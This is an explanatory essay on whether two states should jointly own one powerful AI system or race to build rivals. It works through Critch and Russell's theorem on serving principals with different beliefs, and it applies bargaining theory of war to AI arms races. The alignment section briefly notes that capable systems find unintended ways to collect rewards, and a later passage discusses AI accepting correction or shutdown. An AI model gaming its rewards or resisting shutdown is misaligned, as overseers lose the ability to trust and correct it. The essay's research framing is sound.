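# Sharing One Powerful AI System or Racing to Build Rivals: Disagreement Between States, Arms Races and Safety

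## The argument that disagreement leads to a race, step by step

Two states that can each build a very powerful AI system can either build one together and direct it jointly, or build one each. The system is autonomous, meaning that it makes decisions over long periods without a person approving each one. States that share it must therefore agree beforehand on what it should do in situations nobody has yet encountered, including those where their interests conflict. States that build separately avoid that negotiation, but each then faces a rival with a powerful system of its own.

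Andrew Critch, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, described this choice in January 2017. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked readers to picture two nations, "allies or adversaries", deciding whether to cooperate in deploying such a system. That October he repeated the argument with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. As Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, put it, the danger unfolds in a chain that breaks into four claims:

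1. If the nations cannot agree on what a jointly owned system should do, joint ownership may attract them less than building separate systems.
2. Separate building could lead to an arms race in ever more powerful military AI.
3. The race puts both nations under time pressure.
4. Each nation then has less time to make its own system safe and to align it with its own values, so "everyone loses".

Neither paper proves any of this. The theorem in both concerns only how a shared system should weigh two owners who hold different beliefs about the world. The race argument is given as a reason to want such a theorem. It appears in the introduction of the January paper and among the implications in the conclusion of the October paper, where Critch says his main motive for the work is to avert such races. The wording is mostly cautious ("may be less attractive", "could lead to"), but the argument ends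 with the flat statement that everyone loses.

Peer review did not test the chain either. In 2018 Desai, Critch and Russell presented a version of the theorem at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The paper's introduction keeps the two nations and the remark that developers have reason to cooperate instead of racing, but it drops the passage that leads from disagreement to an arms race. The three reviews that accompany the paper deal with the proofs, the assumptions and the experiment, and none mentions racing.

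### The terms of the argument

A *principal* is a party on whose behalf an AI system acts. In Critch's example, a couple who buy a domestic robot are both its principals, and the robot has to do something when their commands conflict. A *policy*, in this technical sense, is the rule that determines what the system does in every situation it may observe. For example, the robot's policy might be to turn off the stove and then go to the baby if the baby cries while the robot is cooking. Formally, a policy takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each action it could take next.

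*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its principals intend. If a robot is told to keep the floor clear and throws the children's toys in the bin, it has followed its instruction but missed the aim. Such failures are harder to spot in systems that learn by trial and reward. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that rewards are only a proxy for what people want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect them. Trainers can see what a system does but know little about why, and very different goals can produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change. Critch and Russell treat alignment with a single person as a hard problem in its own right, and having two principals adds a further problem.

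Principals can disagree about values or about beliefs, and the two are easy to confuse. A *value disagreement* is about which outcomes are good, as when one spouse wants a quiet evening and the other wants a party. A *belief disagreement* is about what is true or likely, as when both spouses want to get home dry but disagree about whether it will rain. States can have belief disagreements about who would win a race and how hard alignment will turn out to be. Critch and Russell separate the two kinds in their mathematics by giving each principal a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a set of probabilities. The race passage doesn't make this distinction, since it mentions only a failure to agree on a policy, which either kind of disagreement could cause.

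An arrangement is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Critch illustrates his theorem with two people, Alice and Bob, who share a cake. Each scores 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. An even split of the whole cake is Pareto-optimal, but a split that wastes a slice is not. Giving Alice the whole cake is also Pareto-optimal, since any change in Bob's favour would leave her with less. Critch concedes that a policy that serves one nation and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal too, though no two nations would agree on it. One of the NIPS reviewers doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto-optimality at all, because people often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that is unfair to them.

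Whether anyone signs depends on the *outside option*, which is what a party expects to get if there is no deal. (Critch uses the negotiators' term, "best alternative to negotiated agreement".) If Alice can bake a cake at home that is worth 25 to her, she will turn down the half worth 20. For a state, the outside option is building its own system. In symbols, state *j* accepts a policy π only if

E*ⱼ*[U*ⱼ*; π] ≥ d*ⱼ*

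where U*ⱼ* is how the state scores outcomes, E*ⱼ* is the expected score under policy π on the state's own beliefs, and d*ⱼ* is its outside option. Critch lists this condition first among the problems his theorem leaves open. The theorem compares one shared policy with another. The comparison on which the race argument turns, between sharing and going alone, lies outside it.

*Enmity* measures how much worse a party finds a rival's success than its own. The term comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models an AI race. Critch cites a later printing of the paper when he mentions racing under time pressure. In the model, a team's own success is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 minus the enmity. A football supporter who does not mind which club wins the league has an enmity of 0, and one who thinks a win for the neighbouring club would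 be as bad as the stadium burning down has an enmity of 1.

Suppose a state could stand aside for a rival that is certain to build a safe system. With an enmity of 0.1 on that scale, standing aside is worth 0.9, so the state should push ahead only if its own system has a better than 90% chance of avoiding disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, standing aside is worth only 0.1, so a chance above 10% is enough. Enmity is distinct from disagreement over values, since two governments with identical ideas of a good society may each badly want to be in charge.

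### What could prove each claim wrong

No single kind of evidence reaches all four claims.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to agree on a policy makes separate systems more attractive | Bargaining theory; past attempts by states to share a technology | A deal between states with opposed values; a split between states with shared values |
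| Separate building becomes a race | The history of arms races; the present conduct of governments | Separate programmes that neither state hurries, or that both agree to limit |
| A race creates time pressure | Formal models and experiments; the conduct of AI developers | A leader that uses its lead to slow down |
| Time pressure lowers safety, and everyone loses | Studies of deadlines and competition; the safety record of the nuclear and space programmes | A race without loss of safety; a winner that does better than it would have done by sharing |

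Read strictly, the claim about agreement is close to true by definition. If no policy gives both states at least their outside options, then at least one of them prefers to build alone. Differing values are only one possible reason why states fail to agree. Critch mentions another, which is that the parties are more likely to give up if bargaining is difficult or complicated, even when a deal exists that both would accept.

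Examples of enemies cooperating are easy to find. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a treaty limiting nuclear tests. This is at best a partial counterexample to the claim that disagreement leads to a race, because the two governments shared a way of monitoring each other and kept their weapons separate. But it shows that states with opposed values can still reach a technical agreement when the stakes are very high.

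In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a way for the two countries to share AI development without agreeing on a single policy for everything. The countries would merge leading laboratories, train one base model and then tune two versions of it, each to one country's values. They would also divide the computing power for running the models about equally. Goldstein and Salib see credibility as the obstacle to simply exchanging models, because a state could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. If they are right, distrust would be enough to cause a split between the two countries, so a split would be weak evidence about their values.

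The argument's last step is also in tension with its first. If both states fully believe that racing leaves too little time for safety and that everyone loses, each expects less from going alone and will accept shared policies it would otherwise have refused. Critch starts his introduction from this idea, saying that institutions which understand the risks have a large incentive to cooperate. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), the post announcing his result, makes the stronger claim that the gap between a superintelligence with one group's values and one with another group's "pales" beside the gap between an aligned system and a misaligned one. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, that is a claim that enmity ought to be low.

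MIRI's post attributes racing to the wide range of beliefs developers hold about how difficult alignment is, and it warns against taking research on preventing arms races as a sign that self-defeating races are rational. This explanation depends more on beliefs and less on values. Two states could race even without disagreeing about alignment, if both wrongly think it is easy. A state that understands the danger might still race if its enmity toward its rival is high enough, or if it expects the rival to cheat on any deal.

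It takes a further argument to show that building separate systems leads to a race. A couple who buy two robots may have what Critch calls "domestic disputes between domestic robots" without starting an arms race. States could also run separate programmes under agreed limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes countries restricting the size of new training runs, which would give both sides more time for technical safety work if each could check on the other. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. These are only proposals, but they show that states have a third option besides sharing a system or racing. Rendall and colleagues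 accept that a race would be dangerous but doubt that the United States and China are clearly in one now. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race becomes widely accepted. Perceived threat could then lead to a race even if no negotiation over a shared system had failed.

Racing probably puts the state that is behind under time pressure, but its effect on the leader is less clear. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for the United States to compete fiercely, which held that a healthy lead could be partly "cashed in" for extra work on alignment. They answer that this assumes a government willing to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. This disagreement is about what a leader would do, so the conduct of actual leaders can inform it. The Center for American Progress, a think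 tank in Washington, describes time as what the control of AI most lacks and blames economic as well as geopolitical pressure. Companies competing for customers might hurry even if their governments had agreed to share, so we need to measure how much pressure rivalry between states adds.

It is plausible that less time means less safety, but this is an empirical claim about how people work under deadlines. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, some races involve no loss of safety, because cutting precautions adds too little speed to be worth the risk. Even if deadlines alone did little harm, a race could reduce safety in other ways. Rendall and colleagues say it would divert resources from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

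The claim that "everyone loses" requires a further condition. A race could make a disaster somewhat more likely and still leave the winner better off, by its own standards, than if it had shared the system equally. Both states lose only if the added risk outweighs what each expected to gain by winning. How large that risk must be depends on how much each state minds the other's success.

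## How one system could serve two states that disagree

Two states may fail to agree on a shared system because their aims are incompatible, or only because nobody has offered them a policy that both would like. Critch and Russell's theorem helps tell these cases apart. For owners who differ in both beliefs and values, it describes the policies that cannot be made more attractive to one owner without becoming less attractive to the other. Some of these policies appeal to both sides more than an ordinary compromise does.

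### Shared beliefs and fixed weights

The theorem extends a result from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered a group whose members choose between gambles by expected utility, meaning that they score every outcome, multiply each score by its probability and prefer the gamble with the higher total. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* sets out the conditions these preferences must meet. For example, if one gamble is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both must not reverse the ranking.

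Suppose the group also chooses in this way and respects the *ex-ante Pareto* principle: if one gamble is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group. ("Ex ante" means judged before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out.) Then the group must score outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' scores.

Critch and Russell derive the matching rule for an AI system with two owners who share one set of beliefs. The system's policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of

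w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the owners' utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to 1. The weights stay the same whatever the system observes.

Alice and Bob's cake shows why this works. Giving Alice the whole cake yields scores of (30, 0), halving it (20, 20), and giving it all to Bob (0, 30). The owners can also draw lots between these policies, which adds the points on the straight lines between them. On a graph, the best results form two straight edges that meet in a corner at the even split. Maximising a weighted sum is like laying a ruler across the graph at an angle and pushing it outwards to the last point it can touch.

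If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, that last point is the even split. Above 2/3 Alice gets the whole cake, and below 1/3 Bob does. At exactly 1/3 the ruler lies along an edge, so every lottery between "all to Bob" and "half each" is equally good.

### Different beliefs and moving weights

If the owners hold different beliefs, fixed weights no longer give them the best they can get. Critch and Russell's Theorem 3 states that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, the system chooses at every step the action α that maximises

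w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | h, α]

Here *a* stands for the actions the system has taken, *o* for everything it has observed, and *h* for the two together. P₁(o | a) is the probability of those observations given those actions, under the first owner's original beliefs. E₁[U₁ | h, α] is the score the first owner would now expect if the system took action α and then followed its policy. The second owner's terms are defined in the same way.

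The system uses each owner's beliefs to judge how good an action is for that owner. It multiplies each owner's starting weight by how well that owner's beliefs predicted what the system observed. An owner who predicts well therefore gains influence over the system's aims, as well as credibility about the facts.

The proof treats the weights as probabilities, using an imaginary hidden coin that lands on side 1 with probability w₁ and on side 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on side 1, the world works as the first owner believes, and only the first owner's wishes count. If it lands on side 2, the same holds for the second owner. The best policy for this imaginary gamble is also Pareto-optimal for the two real owners. The system cannot see the coin, but each observation is evidence about how it landed, and the weights change just as the probabilities of the two sides would.

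Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If they tell their robot to halve the cake whatever its colour, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this policy. Bob, by his own beliefs, also expects 27, so both prefer the bet to the split.

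A robot that follows Theorem 3 with equal starting weights will settle this bet without any separate instruction. If it sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. This gives 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of 90:10, and its ranking of the three actions changes:

| Action | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Weighted total at 50:50 | Weighted total at 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
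| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

Before the robot sees the cake's colour, splitting the cake in half scores highest. Once it sees that the cake is red, giving Alice the whole cake scores highest. If the cake is green, the weights move to 10:90 and Bob gets the whole cake.

Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can produce this result. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always halves the cake, so both owners get 20. If her weight is outside that range, one owner gets the whole cake whatever the colour.

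The bet beats an even split only if the owners disagree strongly enough. With equal starting weights and equally strong opposing beliefs, each owner must be more than two-thirds sure. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, each would expect 18 from the all-or-nothing policy, less than from halving the cake. The rule handles this case correctly, because seeing red would move the weights only to 60:40 and the robot would still halve the cake.

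The race argument depends on how the 27 compares with the outside option. If Alice and Bob each have the home-baked cake worth 25 to fall back on, both will refuse the even split but accept the bet. Refusing the even split therefore doesn't mean their interests are too far apart for sharing. Their disagreement about the colour lets them agree where they otherwise would have failed to.

However, the gain is partly an illusion, because Alice and Bob cannot both be right. The bet is better than the split for Alice only if the true chance of red is above two-thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one-third. Somebody with a single estimate of the chance would therefore never recommend the bet to both. The policy makes both owners more willing to sign without producing any more cake.

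### Two states and a forecast

Critch and Russell mention that shareable AI might make possible a web-based security system shared by several nations. Suppose that two states, North and South, jointly own such a system, which starts by giving their wishes equal weight. North puts the chance that the coming year's largest cyberattack will hit a power network at 80%, and South puts it at 30%. If the attack does hit a power network, the weights shift to a ratio of 0.8 to 0.3, or about 73:27 in North's favour. If it doesn't, they shift to 0.2 to 0.7, or about 22:78. From then on, the system favours the state that made the better forecast whenever the two states' wishes conflict, even on questions unrelated to power networks.

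North and South can both welcome this arrangement because each expects, by its own forecast, to hold about 63% of the weight on average after the first year. These expectations add up to more than 100% only because the states disagree.

The effect compounds, so if both states keep the same odds every year and the largest attack hits a power network three years in a row, North's share rises to about 95%. A state that had called such an attack impossible would lose all its weight the first time one happened. A government might accept a bet over cake on these terms but refuse one that could leave it with no say over a system it helped build.

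The system also has to evaluate each possible decision separately under each state's beliefs. If it considers moving staff to protect power networks, it calculates the benefit to North using North's forecasts and the benefit to South using South's. It never uses its own forecasts, which is an odd restriction for a very powerful system that might predict attacks better than either government. If both states trusted its forecasts over their own, they would in effect share one set of beliefs, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would apply again.

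Some disagreements cannot become bets of this kind, because the shared system can settle a bet only on something it will observe. If each state is confident that it would win a race to build separate systems, that confidence makes refusing to share more attractive. But the states cannot use the shared system to bet on who would win, because if they share, the race doesn't happen.

### Disagreement over values

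The owners cannot bet on a difference in values. No observation can show that Alice was right to want the cake, so her weight and Bob's stay where they started. They therefore have to settle any conflict between their aims when they choose the starting weights, and the theorem does not determine what these should be.

No ratio of weights, even an equal one, has a clear meaning until the owners agree on a common scale for their utility scores. These scores record how a person ranks gambles, and multiplying all of them by ten leaves every ranking unchanged. If Bob scored half a cake at 200 and a whole one at 300, he would make the same choices as before. But a robot with weights of 50:50 would now give him the whole cake, because this yields a weighted total of 150, against 110 for the even split.

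Economists have long disputed whether such a scale exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern social choice theory, held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". It also notes that most theorists have moved past the negative readings of Arrow's famous theorem. Two governments could agree on a scale without resolving the philosophical question, but each would have reason to prefer the scale that favoured it.

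The weights the states choose may also fail to determine a single deal. In the cake example, a weight of exactly 1/3 for Alice makes a range of lotteries equally good, from one that gives her nothing to one that gives her 20. Some of these may give her less than her outside option. Critch suggests adjusting the owners' utility functions very slightly, so that the straight edges on the graph become curves and each weight selects a single point.

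A strong disagreement over beliefs can sometimes make the quarrel over weights less important. When Alice and Bob agree about the colour, the robot treats them evenly only if Alice's starting weight is between about 33% and 67%. When they disagree, each with 90% confidence, any starting weight between about 18% and 82% leads to the same bet.

Two states can therefore find sharing a system more attractive when their forecasts differ than when they agree on everything, provided that the system will observe the outcomes. Opposed values do not make sharing more attractive.

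### What the theorem assumes

Critch and Russell call it a critical assumption that the owners know each other's beliefs and know that this knowledge is mutual. It means that Alice has heard Bob's forecast, has considered why he might hold it and still doesn't want to change her own. States with secret intelligence are rarely in that position. If South is confident about next year's attacks, North may suspect that South has seen something North has not. Critch suggests that North could give up some control over the system in return for what South knows, but he leaves the procedure to later work.

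A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Desai and colleagues objected that owners may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. Another reviewer said that owners have an interest in supplying an accurate model of the world because the system rewards good predictions, and that this removes the problem of cheating.

The cake example shows that this hope is too optimistic. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake is red but claims to be undecided. If the cake is red, the weights move to about 83:17 and she still gets all of it. If it is green, they move only to about 36:64, and the robot halves the cake. By her true beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, more than the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob's expectation falls to 18, below what he would get from a plain split. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems, and adds that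 parties may exaggerate their outside options to win a higher weight.

The owners must also know the policy in full, and the system must carry it out faithfully and remember everything it has observed. This assumes that somebody has already solved the alignment problem for a system with a single owner, and that each state can inspect complicated software and be satisfied that the other has not tampered with it. According to Critch, the hardest problem is that the mathematical setting treats the machine as cleanly separated from the world around it. A real system could be copied or simulated, and he warns that the parties might unwittingly give it a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

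Finally, the model assumes that the two states do nothing after they choose the policy, and that the system then runs to the end without them. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually remain in the environment where their agents operate, and they leave this case to future work. The assumption matters a great deal, because a state that has lost its bet and most of its influence has an obvious reason to leave the arrangement.

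### Later work on systems with several principals

Desai and colleagues built a small system that follows the rule and named the approach *negotiable reinforcement learning*. They tested it in FrozenLake, a simple game in which a simulated robot crosses a grid of squares. One principal wanted the robot to reach squares marked 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach squares marked 2 and believed the ice was slippery, giving each move a one-in-five chance of going astray.

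When the ice was in fact not slippery, the robot first headed for a square marked 2. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned round and went to a square marked 1. Eight successes were certain under the first principal's beliefs but had a probability of about 17% under the second's, so they shifted the ratio of weights by a factor of six in the first principal's favour. When the ice was slippery, the robot's first move went wrong. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the robot went to a square marked 2.

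The experiment confirms that the mathematics can run as a program, but it provides little evidence about negotiation, because the researchers typed in the beliefs and goals as numbers and nobody had to agree to anything. The reviewers wanted more varied and demanding tests. One also disputed the name, because the system calculates its policy from models it receives in advance, whereas reinforcement learning normally means learning from trial and reward.

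Real systems would have to find out what their owners want, and the owners could mislead them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem by extending the *assistance game*, a model in which a robot helps a person whose goals it must infer from the person's behaviour. When the robot helps only one person, the two share the same goal, so that person benefits if the robot guesses correctly. With several people, the robot tries to maximise a combination of their interests, and each of them may gain by misleading it.

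They drew on a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about collective decisions. It shows that a rule that gives nobody a reason to act strategically must let one person decide, limit the choice to two outcomes, or use chance to mix rules of these kinds. The theorem holds when people may have any of a wide range of preferences. It applies to robots that learn from demonstrations as well as to elections.

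Fickinger and colleagues then looked for cases where deception helped, using a five-by-six grid with three kinds of feature. A simulated person who liked the first two kinds gave the robot a demonstration alongside another person. The first person did best by being honest when the other liked only the first kind, but did better by misrepresenting their own tastes when the other liked only the third. This is one small simulation, but it suggests that principals have more reason to misrepresent their preferences when they have less in common, which is also when accurate information is most important for a shared system.

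The same paper shows that several principals are harder to serve than one, even when they are honest. Once a robot learns a single person's favourite option, it can keep choosing it. With several people, knowing each one's favourite does not reveal how much they would mind the alternatives, so the robot may go on making a poor choice indefinitely. For two states, this would be like knowing each government's opening demand but not what it would concede.

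That December, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. If people have to live with the results of their own demonstrations, lying has a drawback, because a person who pretends to love one task to influence the robot must then spend time on that task. The paper calls such arrangements *collegial* and proves that honesty becomes the best strategy once people care enough about those direct results compared with what the robot does afterwards.

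A weaker version of the effect appears in voting. When three voters choose among three options by simple plurality, a third of the possible preferences allow manipulation if a vote has no direct consequences for the person who casts it. The share falls to a ninth if the direct consequences count as much as the collective result.

This remedy is a poor fit for the case of two states. It works when the demonstration matters a great deal and the robot's later conduct matters less. With a very powerful system, whatever a government does while instructing it will be trivial compared with the decades of decisions the system makes afterward. Gibbard's result applies fully in that situation.

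More recent research has made progress on parts of the problem. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games from toy settings with around ten possible goals to one with about 10⁴⁰⁰, but the game still has one human and one assistant who want the same thing. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) models several principals, each offering incentives to the same language model as it produces its answer. The method computes the resulting equilibrium without retraining the model. However, the principals are competing objectives, such as those that might guide a chatbot's replies, not parties that could refuse to take part.

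Other recent papers give reasons to doubt that any single set of aims could satisfy everyone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks quickly as more people are included, and concludes that alignment has to be a process of negotiation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews work on combining the values of many people, reports that in formal models, no single objective satisfies all stakeholders at once. But two states need only find a policy that each prefers to going alone, even if their objectives differ.

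Whose interests should come first remains an open question in this literature. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats resolving conflicts between a developer, an operator and a user who all have claims on the same AI agent as partly a matter of governance. It also distinguishes an agent that accepts correction or shutdown from its legitimate principals from one that obeys anyone, and calls designing the first kind an unsolved problem. If two states owned a system, its designers would have to decide whether one state may shut it down alone. If so, either state can end the arrangement whenever the weights move against it. If both must consent, a state that sees the system going wrong needs its rival's permission to stop it.

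## Why states might refuse a deal that would benefit both

Two states may fail to sign a deal even when both prefer it to building alone. Political scientists have studied the same problem in war, where states pass up settlements that would have left both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out the puzzle in a form that later work still uses. War is destructive whoever wins, so two sides that could foresee the outcome could agree to it beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. An explanation of a war must therefore show not only that each side hoped to gain, but also why they could not find a settlement that both preferred, or could not rely on each other to keep it.

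The same reasoning applies to an AI race that makes disaster more likely. Such a race lowers the two states' combined expected gain, so some way of sharing ought to be better for both than racing.

In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 beats it. More generally, let p be the first state's chance of winning a war, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of war to the two states as fractions of what is at stake. Both then prefer to settle if the first state's share lies between

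p − c₁ and p + c₂

The width of this *bargaining range* equals the total that both states would lose by fighting, so a more destructive conflict leaves more settlements that both would prefer to it.

Fearon identifies three reasons why rational states could fail to reach any deal that would benefit both. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to bluff about it. They may face a commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the deal and nobody could stop it. Or the stake may be indivisible, so that no possible settlement would benefit both. He finds indivisibility the least convincing explanation.

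### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

A shared system can compromise on many questions by giving some weight to each owner's wishes. But some questions, such as which government has the last word, may be impossible to split. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. The candidates could in principle have taken turns, but alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have defended the idea at home. Fearon thinks truly indivisible stakes are rare, because states can usually make up for a loss with money or concessions on other matters. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts.

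Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation for war. A war over something indivisible is in effect a lottery, so the two states could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw may refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is cheaper than a lawsuit but of little use if the losing party can go to court anyway.

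A shared AI system could hold such a draw itself, since Critch and Russell allow it to choose between policies at random when it starts. Getting both states to abide by the result would be harder than programming the draw.

### An illustration with a lottery

The numbers in this example are an illustration and not an estimate of real risks. The scores are those of Armstrong and colleagues: 1 for a state's own success, 1 − e for its rival's, where e is enmity, and 0 for a disaster. A race ends without disaster with probability 0.70, and a shared project with probability 0.95. The deal on offer is a binding lottery: the states build one system together and draw lots over whose aims it will serve. For a state that expects to win the race with probability q, and to win the draw with probability s,

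racing is worth 0.70 × [1 − e(1 − q)]

the lottery is worth 0.95 × [1 − e(1 − s)]

Suppose e = 1, the highest enmity on that scale. At even odds, racing is worth 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35 to each state and the lottery is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Both states prefer the lottery, even though they want opposite things from the system. They would also accept uneven odds, as long as each had at least a 37% chance of winning it.

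The result does not depend on e. If the states agree about who is likely to win the race, a lottery with the same odds gives each of them 0.95 times some number, while the race gives 0.70 times that number, so both gain about 36% from the lottery.

Optimism about winning the race can leave no deal that both states would accept. If each state thinks it would win with probability 0.7, each values racing at 0.49. Each then demands at least a 51.6% chance in the draw (0.49 ÷ 0.95), and no draw can satisfy both because the two demands add up to more than 100%. At least one state is overrating its chances, but each can believe it is the other.

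If e = 0.5, each state would find a rival's success half as good as its own. With the same optimism as before, each would value racing at 0.595 and an even lottery at about 0.71. Each would accept any lottery that gave it more than about a 25% chance of winning. A deal would still be possible even if both were certain they would win the race, because each would then value racing at 0.70, slightly less than the even lottery.

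Distrust has a similar effect. Suppose both states accept that the race is even, but each suspects that the other would seize the system if it lost the draw. If a seized system is as safe as the shared one, a 27% chance of seizure is enough to make racing more attractive than the lottery when e = 1. When e = 0.5, the chance would have to be about 79%.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
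| Value of an even lottery | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.475 |
| Value of racing if each state expects to win with probability 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Value of racing if each state expects to win with probability 0.7 | 0.595 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Smallest chance in the draw that each accepts, if each expects to win the race with probability 0.7 | 25.3% | 42.8% | 51.6% |
| Confidence in winning above which no deal exists | no limit | 80% | 68% |
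| Chance of seizure above which racing at even odds is better | 79% | 44% | 26% |

In this example, disagreement over values makes optimism and distrust greater obstacles to a deal, though it does not block one by itself. A state that badly wants its rival to fail has more to lose by giving up a race it expects to win, or by trusting a partner that might cheat.

### Why talking may not cure optimism

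Two states that disagree about who would win a race could in principle compare what they know. Fearon points out that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if the disagreement lasts, at least one side knows something the other doesn't. Both would gain by sharing it, since with an agreed estimate they could identify settlements that both prefer to fighting.

However, each side also wants the better deal. If a rival would ask for less after hearing a government say it would fight, every government would say so, whether it meant it or not, and the rival would learn nothing. Fearon proves a version of this for a simple bargaining model, in which statements do not change the risk of war if governments lose nothing by making them. In July 1914, Russian officials sincerely warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had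 expected some bluster and gave the warning little weight.

Evidence would be more convincing than words, but revealing it can put a state at a military disadvantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, the Japanese government was willing to compromise but couldn't correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians would not have believed claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

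A state that leads in AI would have trouble proving its lead to a rival. It could let the rival examine its best system and the methods behind it, but it might lose the lead by doing so. It could also signal confidence by expanding its national programme at great expense, which would be more credible than a speech but would also escalate the race.

Fearon suggests that leaders' optimism about winning may come less from secrets than from the difficulty of judging a complicated contest. If secrets were the main source, leaders should lower their estimate of winning when a rival stands firm, and he knows of no clear case in which they did. The pace of AI research is also hard to forecast, so two governments with identical evidence could each conclude that they were ahead, and exchanging information would not resolve their disagreement.

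If the states make a deal, there is no race, so they can't bet directly on who would have won it. They could bet on something related, such as whose existing system does better on an agreed test. In the example with e = 1, suppose the winner of the test gets a 60% chance in the draw and the loser gets 40%. If each state is 70% sure of winning the test, each expects a 54% chance in the draw (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), which is more than the 51.6% it demands. Both would then accept the deal, but they would also have a reason to hurry before the test, and taking it would reveal what their systems can do.

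### Promises that a state would later want to break

Two states that agree on every fact can still fail to reach a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on a promise of peace with no sheriff to enforce it. The threat of retaliation, which normally discourages cheating in repeated dealings, doesn't help here because the victim may not survive the first betrayal.

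Neither gunslinger has to be unsure what the other wants. Fearon stresses that in a pure commitment problem, the states understand each other's motives perfectly. Before the First World War, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but everyone could see that it would have less reason to keep the promise once it was strong.

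Powell reduces several such cases to one condition. Bargaining fails when one side's power is about to rise by more than the surplus the deal would create. In the lottery example with e = 1, that surplus is 0.95 − 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.25. Suppose North would learn enough from joint work to raise its chance of winning a later race from 50% to 90%. Racing would then be worth 0.63 to North, 0.28 more than before. North would insist on terms at least that good, leaving South with at most 0.32. South can get 0.35 by racing now, so it would refuse to start joint work. If North's chance would rise only to 80%, South could still get up to 0.39, and a deal would be possible.

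A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to a contest to build superintelligence. It argues that private information and commitment problems add to the risk that a state attacks before its rival finishes, and that commitment problems matter more. A shared project would remove the reason for such an attack only if the states could trust the project, and one of them might betray it in at least three ways.

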